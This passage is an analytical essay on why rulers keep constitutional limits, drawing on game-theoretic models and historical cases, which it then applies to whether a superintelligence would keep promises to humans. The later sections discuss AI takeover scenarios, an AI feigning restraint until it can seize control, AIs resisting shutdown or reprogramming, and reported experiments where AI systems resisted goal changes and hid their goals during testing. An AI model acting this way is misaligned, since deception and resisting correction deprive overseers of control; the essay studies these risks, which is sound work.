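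B may change its mind if the three deal with each other every year and the ruler could turn on B next. Suppose each group defends the other only as long as the other has done the same, and the ruler would rob both groups every year once they stopped defending each other. B then compares losing 1 today by resisting with losing 6 in every later year if it doesn't. It resists as long as it gives next year at least a seventh of the weight it gives this year. The ruler expects to end up with 0 if he robs anyone, so he leaves both groups alone and keeps his 2.

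But he can try to divide them. If he takes 3 from A, gives 1 of it to B and promises never to touch B, then B has 9, more than it had when he respected both groups. B will help him for as long as it trusts him to keep that promise. Rule by plunder can therefore be as stable as limited rule, and the groups may never escape it by themselves, especially if they disagree about what counts as a wrong. In Weingast's account, a constitution helps by giving both groups the same public list of acts to treat as an attack on either.

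Weingast applies this to England, where the two parties acted together only after James II had turned on the Tories as well as the Whigs. The declaration of 1689 then listed abuses that both would resist. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, notes that constitutions often come out of such crises. A crisis can show a favoured group that the ruler's favour will not last.

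### Seeing the same breach

The two groups can act together only if both know what the ruler has done. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) drops the assumption that they do. In its model, a ruler divides a sum among many citizens each year and loses power if enough of them protest. If each citizen sees only his own share, and nobody notices a small protest, the ruler keeps everything. He can cheat some citizens without the rest learning of it, so no one expects enough others to join a protest to make it worthwhile.

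Fearon uses this to explain why countries hold elections at all, given that a ruler who fears a revolt might behave well without them. Everyone knows when an election is due, so they all learn at the same moment if the ruler cancels it. The result also pools what citizens know separately about how he has treated them. Other limits with a fixed date also make it clear to everyone when a ruler has overstepped them. Parliament granted William III the customs revenue for a fixed term, so people could know when the grant ran out without judging whether he was ruling moderately.

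Rulers also need officials to carry out their orders, and officials face the same problem of guessing what their colleagues will do. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that publicly known human rights laws can coordinate officials' expectations. An official who knows that his colleagues recognise an order as illegitimate has more reason to expect them to refuse it too.

Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, add the fear of punishment. In their model, a government announces an unlawful policy and officials decide whether to help. The government then either carries out the policy or returns to the law, which forbids punishing anyone for refusing. When the government's temptation falls within a certain range, the officials' expectations are self-fulfilling. If they expect it to return to the law, they have little to fear from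 refusing, and their refusal makes the policy less worth pursuing, so it returns. If they expect it to persist, they help, and it does.

Naqvi and his co-authors assume that everyone can recognise a violation and that the government cannot change the rule by legal means. Those assumptions did not hold in Egypt or Hong Kong. Mubarak was entitled to appoint Nagib as chief justice, and the Standing Committee was entitled to interpret the Basic Law. Judges and clerks received no plainly unlawful order, so they had no obvious moment to refuse together.

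### A court that can bring its leader down

The captains in Myerson's model overcome the problem by meeting regularly at the leader's court, where they learn if he has cheated one of them. Myerson distinguishes two kinds of court. The members of a weak court can refuse to fight for a leader who cheats, but he stays in power until the next challenger arrives. In a strong court, their loss of confidence triggers an immediate challenge, and he falls.

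His numerical example shows how much this matters. The island yields 90 a year, a challenger appears about once in five years, each battle costs a captain 5, and the leader discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. A leader whom nobody can judge cannot recruit any captains if his rivals have more than about 12. With a weak court, that limit rises to about 16. With a strong court, he can still raise a force against rivals with 38 captains, and competition settles at 30 captains on each side.

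When each side has 30 captains, a captain has an even chance of surviving with his leader in power and will fight only if he is paid at least 2.5 a year. The leader pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15. Allowing for future battles, ruling on these terms is worth 100 to him. With a weak court, he could cheat his captains and keep all 90 until the next challenger, which would be worth 360. The captains can work this out, so none of them would enlist. With a strong court, cheating is worth nothing, so they believe he will pay them and enlist. He gives up five-sixths of the income and accepts a court that can remove him because otherwise he would never win the island.

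The result depends on the threat from challengers. If one came only every thousand years and all the other figures stayed the same, a leader with a weak court could not recruit against a rival with more than 2 captains. A leader with a strong court avoids this problem only because Myerson assumes that the court's members can produce a challenger themselves.

He also discusses rulers such as Stalin, who spread so much suspicion that courtiers could not unite against him. He treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. That explains why they should not have backed Stalin, but it is little help to people who already had.

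Myerson uses "personal constitution" to mean the standards a leader must meet to keep his supporters' trust. A written constitution restrains him if his supporters would react to a breach of it as they would if he cheated one of them. This is more likely if he rose to power while promising to obey it. If leaders in a new democracy built their following through bribery or violence, their supporters have no reason to be shocked when the bribery or violence continues. Outsiders are also unprotected, because a leader can mistreat people his court regards as alien without losing its confidence. Edward I could therefore seize the wealth of the Jews, and China's leaders could imprison Hong Kong's opposition politicians without alarming their own party.

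### Giving challengers real power

A court or parliament that looks independent may still be unable to act. In *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), a study of African autocracies since independence, the political scientist Anne Meng argues that parties and legislatures often leave a dictator as strong as before. They constrain him when they shift power to others, for instance by putting a possible rival in the vice-presidency or the defence ministry, or by fixing in advance who will succeed him. A defence minister has soldiers, and a named successor gives discontented people someone to rally behind.

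Cameroon is one of Meng's cases. President Ahmadou Ahidjo had made the prime minister his constitutional successor, and in 1982 he resigned in favour of Paul Biya, who held that post. Ahidjo tried to regain control the next year and failed. Meng also finds that leaders who enter office weak are the most likely to share power this way, while those who start out strong seldom need to.

Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, asks what kind of legislature would hold back a leader who is free to ignore it. The leader chooses how many members it has and how many votes a proposal needs, and announces a tax. Citizens then decide how much to produce. Once they have produced their goods, he is tempted to raise the tax, much as the king in the loan example was tempted to default. He can bribe enough legislators to pass the increase, or he can override the legislature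 and repress those who voted against it.

The legislators are as selfish as the leader. They oppose him because a leader who tries to raise the tax falls from power along with his allies, and his successor comes from among those who resisted. The size of the legislature and its voting rule determine how many members the leader must bribe or repress. Suppose the legislature has 100 members, raising the tax would gain him 100, and bribing or repressing each member costs him 3. He then gains from raising the tax only if he needs to bribe or repress 33 members or fewer.

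| Votes needed to raise the tax | Members he must bribe | Fewest members who can block him | Cheapest way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 3, by bribery |
| 51 | 51 | 50 | 150, by repression |
| 67 | 67 | 34 | 102, by repression |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 3, by repression |

A unanimity rule protects less than it seems to, because a single member can block the tax and the leader need only deal with that member. A majority rule makes both routes expensive. The size of the legislature also matters. If it had 60 members, the leader could repress a blocking group of 30 at a cost of 90, and he would break his promise.

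Bandeira also finds that citizens must be able to see how members vote, so that they know who opposed the leader and deserves to be spared. The arrangement is harder to sustain in a poor country with a weak political class, and he offers this as one reason constitutions copied from rich countries often fail. His example is Sudan, where the army agreed in a 2019 constitutional charter to share power with civilians, then seized full power in 2021.

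The model depends heavily on the leader being unable to stay in office after defying the legislature, because otherwise its members would have nothing to gain by opposing him. The Crown's opponents in England's Parliament could hope to become ministers, but Egypt's justices could not hope to become president, which perhaps made them easier to replace. Desierto and Koyama (2026) argue more generally that the threat of being deposed or replaced keeps a ruler in check. Philip II's bankers, though, restrained him somewhat without being able to depose him.

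### Eight cases compared

The models and the histories together suggest six things to look for in a limit on a ruler:

- an enforcer whom the ruler cannot command or replace
- a continuing need for the people the limit protects, or for their money
- breaches that others can easily recognise
- a slow or costly route to undoing the limit
- an organised group that would lose if the limit went
- survival through at least one change of ruler

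*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* proposes a shorter list for constitutions without an outside enforcer. They must publicly set clear limits, benefit both the ruler and the citizens, and advance the interests of the groups that matter politically. These conditions roughly match the third, second and fifth items above.

| Limit | Independent enforcer | Continuing need | Breaches easy to see | Undoing slow or costly | Group with a stake | Survived a change of ruler |
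|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England after 1688 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| French Crown | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Philip II | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | One reign only |
| Bank of England since 1997 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Egypt's court | Until 2001 | Faded | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
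| Hong Kong | No | Faded | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Bhutan | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not yet |

Some of these entries are debatable. The English settlement was hard for the king to undo alone, but he and Parliament could change it together with an ordinary Act. Philip's bankers were independent of him, yet they could only refuse new loans, not collect old ones. Anyone can see a president dismiss a Fed governor, but people may disagree for years about whether he had cause.

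Three of the limits have lasted: the English settlement, the Bank of England's independence and, so far, the Federal Reserve's. Three failed, in France, Egypt and Hong Kong. Philip broke his word four times but always came to terms with his bankers, and no king has yet tested Bhutan's constitution.

The clearest difference is how easily the ruler could undo the limit alone. The French king could threaten the bodies that lent to him, Mubarak needed only one appointment, and Beijing needed a vote of a committee it controlled. William III needed Parliament, and a president who wants to end the Fed's independence needs Congress or the courts. Britain fits this pattern less well, because a government with a majority could repeal the Bank's independence in an ordinary session. But it would have to do so in public, and lenders could charge it more the same day. British governments may also have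 kept the limit because they liked cheap borrowing.

An independent enforcer seems to matter for the same reason, but it protects a limit only while it stays independent. Egypt's justices were more independent of the president than the Bank of England's committee is of ministers, until the president used his power to appoint their chief.

The visibility of breaches contributed less to credibility, because people who see a breach still need some way to punish the ruler for it. The French defaults were public, and everyone in Hong Kong knew about the National Security Law on the night it took effect.

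The ruler's need was not enough by itself either. The French Crown needed loans as badly as the English one did, but it usually found new ways to pressure its lenders. The effect of need is clearer within single cases, since Beijing and Mubarak both kept their promises to investors while breaking the ones that protected their opponents.

England offers a similar comparison for organised groups. Between 1708 and 1715, the government's credit rose and fell with the Whigs' power, while the constitution hardly changed.

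The table can't show how much each ruler stood to lose by keeping the limit. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* summarises an argument by Weingast and Sonia Mittal that constitutions last longer if they lower the stakes of politics, because citizens who feel threatened by a government often support unconstitutional action against it. Rulers who feel threatened may also be more likely to break constitutional limits. A British chancellor who respects the Bank's decisions risks, at worst, losing an election, while Mubarak and the Communist Party had reason to see fair elections as a threat to their hold on power.

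Surviving a change of ruler is a poor guide to whether a limit will last. Egypt's court survived the change from Sadat to Mubarak, and Hong Kong's autonomy survived two changes of leadership in Beijing, before both limits failed. A limit that survives such a change did not depend on one man's character, but his successors may still abandon it when they need it less.

### What the written text added

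The wording of a limit seldom decided whether it held. Charles II ignored the act of 1664 that called for a Parliament every three years, whereas William III, who needed Parliament's money, obeyed a similar one. Sadat's 1971 constitution protected private property, but foreign companies stayed away.

Magna Carta went further in 1215 by authorizing 25 barons to enforce it, including by seizing King John's castles, if he broke his word. The pope annulled it within about ten weeks at John's request, and the two sides were soon at war. The barons had no way short of war to hold the king to the agreement.

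Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), looking at a larger set of cases, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of just sixteen years. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe two decades of largely failed efforts by aid agencies to build the rule of law in poor and post-communist countries, which were usually advised to copy the institutions of stable democracies, including written constitutions. They argue that the rule of law is an equilibrium that arises when institutions, beliefs and behaviour support one another, so copying the institutions alone does not produce it. They admit that they don't yet know how to build it where it is missing.

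A text can still help people who already have some power to resist. English ministers knew in advance which orders could end their careers. Egypt's justices relied on particular articles when they forced the government to dissolve two parliaments, and would have struggled to justify this without them. In Weingast's game, the groups can already stop the ruler if they act together, and a list of his forbidden acts helps them do so. Such a list doesn't help a group that would lose even with everyone on its side.

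### How much eight cases can show

Eight cases, chosen because they are well known, are a weak basis for general conclusions. Each of the six features can be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most eight. The features also tend to occur together, so the table can't separate their effects. For example, a group whose money the ruler needs often has the means to organise, and once it has organised it can demand a stronger enforcer.

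The list of features also partly reflects hindsight. Anyone who knows that a single appointment ended the Egyptian court's independence will look for that weakness and rate the case lower for it. A fair test would rate limits before anyone knew whether they would last, and the ratings would often have been wrong. In 1999 an observer could have counted both Egypt's court and Hong Kong's autonomy as successes. The court's rulings had twice led to the dissolution of parliament, and Hong Kong's newspapers were still criticising Beijing two years after the handover.

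The cases are also not independent. The founders of the early American banks knew the Bank of England, and Britain's reformers in 1997 could learn from decades of economic theory and several foreign central banks. If these institutions lasted because they grew up in rich countries with strong courts, the table would wrongly make their design look like the cause.

If Meng is right that rulers accept real limits mainly when they are already weak, there is a more serious difficulty, because that weakness may explain both the limits and the good behaviour. William accepted Parliament's terms in 1693 because he needed money for a war, and that need would also have discouraged him from cheating his lenders. Bhutan's fourth king was an exception, since he gave up power that few people were asking him to surrender, but he also seems to have been unusually unlikely to abuse it.

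The comparisons within a single country are more reliable, because the ruler and much else stay the same while one thing varies. For example, Hong Kong's courts kept their independence in commercial disputes but lost much of it in security cases. These comparisons still cannot rule out every other explanation, since Beijing may have cared more about elections than contracts from the start.

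## Would a superintelligence have reason to keep limits nobody could enforce?

Four of the six features compared across the historical cases concern incentives: an independent enforcer, a continuing need for the people protected, a group with a stake in the limit, and survival through a change of ruler. Probably none of them would hold for a unitary superintelligence.

The economist Henry Thompson thinks a superintelligence might still treat humans tolerably. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants, for example, to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step through four models.

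### Sanctions and rivals

In the first model, a human government can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it, capping its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI would rather steal than trade if nobody responds, but it would rather trade than be caught and punished. Its choice therefore depends on whether humans would respond. If the stolen zinc is worth 20 to them and it costs 8 to recover the zinc and punish the theft, they will respond, and the AI will trade. If that costs 30, they will accept the loss, and the AI will steal. Thompson compares this with the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

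The government here has the same role as the council in the king's loan example, but only while the AI cannot evade or reverse the punishment. No human institution could overrule a unitary superintelligence.

Thompson's second model has several equally strong AIs, each dominating its own area. Humans can't punish any of them, but they can move some of their production to a neighbour that takes less. An AI that seized everything would therefore lose much of its future income, so if it is patient enough, it takes a moderate share each year. This protects humans only if the AIs compete. In Thompson's account, humans have nowhere to go if the AIs collude, and a single superintelligence would leave them in the same position.

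A powerful AI's own subordinates might also resist it. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs it might not control. Those AIs could restrain it much as Myerson's captains restrained their leader. Thompson sets this possibility aside by assuming his AI can control its sub-agents, and the definition of a unitary superintelligence also rules it out.

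### A ruler with a long future

In the third model, there is a single AI that humans can neither punish nor escape. Thompson applies Olson's argument about secure autocrats to this AI, which would tax moderately so that people kept producing. A digital mind can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so Thompson expects it to care about the distant future more than any human ruler would.

Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything this year, and *s* what it gets in each later year if it has done so. Let *T* be what it collects each year if it taxes instead, and δ its discount factor, the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. Taxing for ever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

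δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose a superintelligence could either seize 100 once or tax 40 a year forever, and that people who had lost everything would produce nothing more. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, seizing is worth 100 and taxing is worth 40/0.1 = 400. The AI would prefer to seize only if its discount factor were below 0.6, which would be very short-sighted.

But the AI could also use the seized land, mines and power stations itself. If its machines could produce 60 a year from them, seizing would be worth 100 + 0.9 × 60/0.1 = 640, and the AI would no longer have a reason to hold back.

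| Yearly yield to the AI after seizing | Value of seizing | Value of taxing | Lowest discount factor at which it taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 280 | 400 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 370 | 400 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 460 | 400 | None |
| 60 | 640 | 400 | None |

Thompson rules out the last two rows by assumption. In his model, the AI always gets less in the years after a seizure than it would from taxing, because humans produce less and nothing makes up for the loss. If machines could make up for it, the AI's patience, which protects humans in his model, would instead give it more reason to seize. With a yield of 60 and a discount factor of 0.99, taxing is worth 4,000 and seizing 6,040, so the advantage of seizing grows from 240 to 2,040.

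### How hard humans are to replace

Thompson defends his assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. The AI may be better than humans at everything, including mining zinc, but it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as designing nanomachines. It would then do better to leave the mining to humans and tax them.

This shows that the AI could gain from human work as long as humans have land and energy to work with, but not that it would gain by leaving them the land and energy. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them, partly because they could use the land that grew the horses' feed for something else. An AI able to build its own workers would compare what it gets from humans with what its machines could make from the same land and energy.

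Humans would probably be hard to replace at first, because somebody has to run the mines and power stations while the AI builds its machines. If that took ten years, the AI might tax people for ten years and then seize their property. Hong Kong similarly lost much of its leverage as the mainland grew, so Beijing's promises could become less secure even if its aims stayed the same.

Even where this kind of restraint works, the AI is taking whatever share brings in the most over time, which is different from keeping a promise. It has no reason to protect people who produce nothing, such as the very old or the seriously ill. Thompson suggests that it might also bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because humans who trusted the limit would invest more and give it more to tax. But, like the king without a council, it could not convince them unless keeping the limit already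 brought it more than breaking it.

### Payment in advance

In the last of Thompson's models, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same human zinc. It has no reason to preserve future output, so it would steal whatever it found. Humans therefore produce only enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so to get more it has to pay first and wait for delivery. Thompson adapted this model from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

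If the trade is worth *E* to the AI, and leaving humans alone and looking elsewhere is worth *I*, the AI pays in advance when its discount factor for the waiting period is at least *I*/*E*. With *E* = 50 and *I* = 30, a discount factor of 0.6 is enough. If the AI could get 45 elsewhere, it would need a discount factor of 0.9, and if it could get more than 50, it would never pay.

This bargain also depends on the AI needing human work. Humans can refuse to mine, but an AI with its own machines could take the land and mine the ore itself. It might also force people to work, though forced workers usually have little reason to work well.

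Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans have no credible sanctions, they have no way to leave, and the AI is short-sighted. With a unitary superintelligence, the first two conditions hold by definition, so in his account humans would have to rely on its patience. If he is right, training AIs to care only about the near future would be a mistake. Judging by the worked numbers, though, the AI's patience would protect humans only while they were hard to replace.

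### Giving AIs something to lose

While AIs are still weak enough for humans to punish, the law could give both sides more reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law instead gives them reason to attack each other. Companies own their AIs and may switch them off or reprogram them. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and humans can foresee the resistance and have reason to act first. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to attack whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

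Threats of punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off, because it has nothing left to lose. Granting it a right to stay switched on would not help much either. Salib and Goldstein think humans could not credibly promise to keep respecting that right as AIs became more capable. The right would also benefit AIs at humans' expense, so humans would always have a reason to withdraw it.

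They propose instead to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Humans might, for example, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce bargains this small, but if either side broke a pact not to destroy the other, nobody would be left to sue. Schelling similarly advised splitting large bargains into small ones. The expected value of billions of future trades could then exceed what either side would gain by destroying the other. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose.

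Salib and Goldstein apply this argument to "moderately powerful" AIs, which can do humans serious harm but still have reason to want what humans and their courts can offer. Courts could not hold a unitary superintelligence to its contracts, though they could still hold humans to theirs. In the example of the king's loan, this would be like a law that bound only the lender, when the king's promise was the one in doubt. Rights might still matter earlier, if they reduced the risk of conflict while AIs were developing and humans were deciding how much power to give them.

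*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own the computing resources they need to exist and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It argues that even a superintelligence would have rational reasons to stay loyal to a contract on these terms, partly because the contract would protect AIs from each other. That reason applies only to an AI with rivals to fear.

### No honour and no penalty

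An AI that neither needed nor feared humans would keep its word only if it wanted to. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that it would. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of their book about superintelligence, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. The humans agree to let it grow, and in return it promises to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse this deal.

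Yudkowsky and Soares's first reason is that an AI probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake. They explain human honour as a by-product of evolution. People who keep their word win trust, but the benefit comes much later, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an instinct for when their reputation was at stake. That dislike sometimes leads people to keep promises that no longer benefit them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to get the practical benefits that honour brings humans, including by keeping promises when that is useful to it, but without the dislike of cheating.

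Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour is unreliable when one side is much stronger. European colonists made treaties with Native American tribes, then broke some of those treaties and drove the tribes off the land once the tribes could no longer resist. But they acknowledge that people vary a great deal, and that many rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

Their second reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its promise. They describe the colonists as playing the last round of a game, much like the final period in Barro and Gordon's model. An AI would reach that round when it could take what it wanted from humans without needing them again.

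The second argument is hard to dispute for a unitary superintelligence, because the absence of any outside penalty is part of the definition. The first is more open to dispute, because it is a prediction about how training will turn out. Developers can train an AI to keep its word, test several versions and discard the ones that cheat, which nobody could do with a king. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests adding the content of legal rules to the written specifications that developers use to shape an AI's behaviour, which would provide material for such training. An AI that really cared about keeping promises would not need an enforcer, and its motive would not disappear when it became strong.

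A superintelligence's growing power might make its promises easier to keep. If it controlled much of the universe, meeting human needs would take only a tiny part of its resources, so even a mild preference for honesty might be enough for it to keep them. It would also have a reason to preserve that preference when it improved itself, because a version without the preference would break promises that the current version cares about.

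Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but expect them to stop as they become more intelligent. They think that training on examples of kept promises would at best produce a preference loosely related to promise-keeping. They compare it with the human taste for ice cream, which came from evolutionary pressure to reproduce but does little to help people reproduce. A superintelligence might satisfy its preference in some way that did humans no good. They also argue that the mature AI should count as a different person from the young one, much as most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four.

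Nobody has trained a superintelligence, so neither side can test its prediction directly, and the evidence from existing systems is mixed. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals and hid those goals when they believed they were being tested. The resistance suggests that an AI can keep its aims under pressure, which would be reassuring if those aims included keeping its word. But the concealment means that developers might think they had trained an honest AI when they had not. Training for honesty still seems more promising than the other remedies for a unitary superintelligence, because it doesn't assume that humans will keep some power over it. Humans would have to rely on the AI's character, though, and character was also the hardest to verify of a ruler's reasons for keeping his word.

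### Promises made before the power arrives

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states, namely how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it seemed likely to acquire AI that would let it dominate them. An adversary that expected to be dominated might go to war to prevent it, so even a well-meaning government would want to show that it would not abuse its advantage. The paper identifies two difficulties in doing so.

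The power shift problem is that limits which bind a party now may not bind it once it is much stronger. A fine that would hurt the United States today might be trivial if AI made the country many times richer, and trading partners would lose influence over it if it no longer needed them.

The type shift problem is that the party's aims may change before it gets the power, even if its conduct today shows what it wants now. Presidents leave office, and officials who stay may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach.

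Patell and Guest show formally how little doubt it takes to start a war. Suppose that an adversary would lose 10 by fighting now and 100 by being dominated later. If it thinks a restrained government will turn aggressive with probability *p*, then it would lose 100 × *p* on average by waiting. It will attack if *p* is above 0.1, even if it is certain that the present government means well.

A government could try to prove its intentions by accepting a disadvantage. International relations scholars call this a costly signal, and there are four kinds.

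| Signal | When the party pays | Does the payment depend on how it behaves later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, it recovers some or all if it keeps its word | Assets that a third party holds as security |

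An adversary can't use sunk or instalment costs to tell a restrained government from a patient aggressor. Suppose a preventive war would cost either of them 30. A restrained government gains nothing from domination, so it would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressor that expects to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war saves it 30 and preserves its chance to dominate. The aggressor will therefore pay any price the restrained government would.

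Tying hands is different because the party is penalized only if it breaks its word. If domination would gain an aggressor 100 but bring a penalty of 100 or more, the aggressor would do at least as well by holding back. The adversary then doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces, just as the lender could trust a king with a strong enough council without judging his character. Reducible costs can do the same with assets. Patell and Guest suggest, for example, that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it has little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked, its hosts could seize or destroy the chips. But losing the chips would have to outweigh an enormous gain, and a dominant country might be able to take them back by force.

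Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where adversaries are unsure what will happen. Adversaries may doubt that AI can confer such dominance, or that the United States would use it against them. They may also expect to catch up, in which case a promise only has to hold until they do.

### When the AI is the party making the promise

Even a dominant United States would contain people who could penalize it for breaking a promise. Voters, courts and Congress might object, and soldiers might refuse an order. Patell and Guest's more modest proposals, such as giving Congress more say over the first use of force, would strengthen some of these people. A unitary superintelligence would contain no such people, because its copies act together. It would therefore face almost no penalty for breaking its word, and no promise it made while weak could increase that penalty.

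Time would not help either. Adversaries of the United States could hope to catch up, but a unitary superintelligence by definition has no rival, and humans would have little prospect of becoming one. They would have to shut the AI down before it became too strong. An AI with hostile aims would therefore have the same reason as the patient aggressor to make any sacrifice humans asked for as proof of good intentions. It could hand over valuable inventions, submit to years of restrictions or give up most of its computing power, as long as it expected to recover what it gave up after it took control.

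An AI's aims could also change in ways that a government's can't. Its developers may retrain it, and it may rewrite itself or build a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a four-year-old's promise applies most strongly here, because the AI that makes the promise may be much less intelligent than the one expected to keep it. An AI might still be steadier than a state, since it has no elections and could deliberately preserve its aims from one version to the next, but whether that would be reassuring depends on what its aims are.

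Humans could watch whether each new version kept the promises of the last, as England's lenders watched a new king or ministry. That would be useful evidence, but they would have collected all of it while they could still switch the AI off. Egypt's court outlasted one ruler but later lost its independence.

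## Could a superintelligence bind itself in a way humans could check?

Two of the six features from the historical cases don't depend on the AI needing or fearing anyone: others can easily recognise a breach, and the limit is slow or difficult to undo. A superintelligence that wanted humans to believe its promises might try to provide both, and might even build the independent enforcer it lacks. For each measure, humans would want to know what it binds, who could undo it and how they could tell that it worked.

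Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes six ways AI systems might make believable commitments to one another. They could become transparent enough to read each other's minds, set up a powerful arbitrator, pass trust along a network of AIs that already know each other, build automatic commitment devices, delegate decisions to agents with different aims, or rely on repeated dealings. The paper says little about commitments to humans, and two of the six methods clearly fail for a single superintelligence. It has no other AIs to form a network with, and repeated dealings prove little, because an AI that expects the stakes to rise has reason to be honest while they are low.

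### Fixing its own goals

The AI could try to fix its goals so that no later version of it would want to break the promise. The kind of training that makes today's AIs refuse certain requests would not be enough, because, as Patell and Guest note, anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo it. A superintelligence that ran its own computers would have that access. It might never undo the training, since an AI that cares about its promise has reason to go on caring, but only its present goals would stop it.

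The promise would also have to carry over to each successor the AI built. An AI that refused to harm people could still help develop one that would harm them. Patell and Guest suggest a rule that each version may help build the next only if the next carries the same guarantee, including this rule.

Such a chain has to be extremely reliable. If each version passes on the guarantee intact 99 per cent of the time, the guarantee has a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten generations but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. A version that had lost the guarantee would have no reason to restore it. A superintelligence might make far fewer errors than human developers do, but humans would have to rely on its own report of the error rate.

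Fixed goals would also be hard to correct. Many safety researchers think developers must be able to change an AI's goals in order to prevent accidents, and this device would remove that ability by design. Patell and Guest add that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. Elster had a similar worry about constitutions that are too hard to amend.

### Constitutions that developers write

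Today developers, not AIs, write down an AI's goals. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its Claude models, under which Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately.

In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall compares Anthropic's control over its AI constitution to the rule of Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure to bind his successors. Anthropic writes the constitution, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time. Hall proposes adding an outside board of five to seven members, which might have the power to delay a model's release by 90 days.

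Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, notes that Anthropic's constitution does not cover some specialised models, and that Anthropic has said models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Defense Department's demand for unrestricted use of Claude, but it relied on its contract, not the constitution. The same month it dropped a pledge in a separate safety policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

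### Dividing itself into agents

A superintelligence could also split itself into agents with separate powers, much as England divided power between the king, Parliament and the courts. One agent might run the factories, and another might have to approve anything that affected humans.

Copies of one mind would make poor checks on each other. Suppose a government can break a promise only if five officials approve, and each independently has an even chance of approving. All five will approve about 3 per cent of the time. Five copies of the same AI with the same information would probably all reach the same answer, so they would all approve about half the time, and requiring the other four approvals would add almost no protection. Copies also share aims, so none would gain by stopping the others.

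The AI could give its agents different aims and real control over resources. They might then check each other, but the AI would no longer be unitary, because it would have created rivals. The agents could still undo the arrangement by agreeing among themselves, and humans might not notice.

Leskelä discusses the related idea of outsiders examining a mind's modules one at a time. Smaller parts might be easier to understand, but Leskelä doubts that an effective mind's parts could be separate enough for this to work. Even if each module looked trustworthy, an AI might use them to do something untrustworthy.

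A superintelligence could also appoint a delegate with different aims. Leskelä gives the example of a company that makes a manager responsible for staying in a market, whatever the profit, so that rivals believe he will fight to stay. A superintelligence could similarly hand decisions about humans to a simpler AI whose only aim was to protect them. But the superintelligence could replace the delegate. McCallum raised the same kind of objection to contracts between governments and their central banks.

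### A separate AI as enforcer

An enforcer might be more useful if the AI could not replace it. Leskelä imagines several AIs of similar ability building an arbitrator together. The arbitrator would be far more capable than any of them, and its only aim would be to judge whether their promises were sincere. Each builder would watch the others, so none could secretly bias it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two superintelligences that build a third they both trust and gradually hand over power to it.

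The arbitrator would probably have to be much more capable than the AIs it judged. Leskelä notes that after years of effort, scientists still struggle to explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though their own brains are far larger. As the AIs improved, the arbitrator would have to grow too, and the AIs might eventually find that it was not worth the resources it used.

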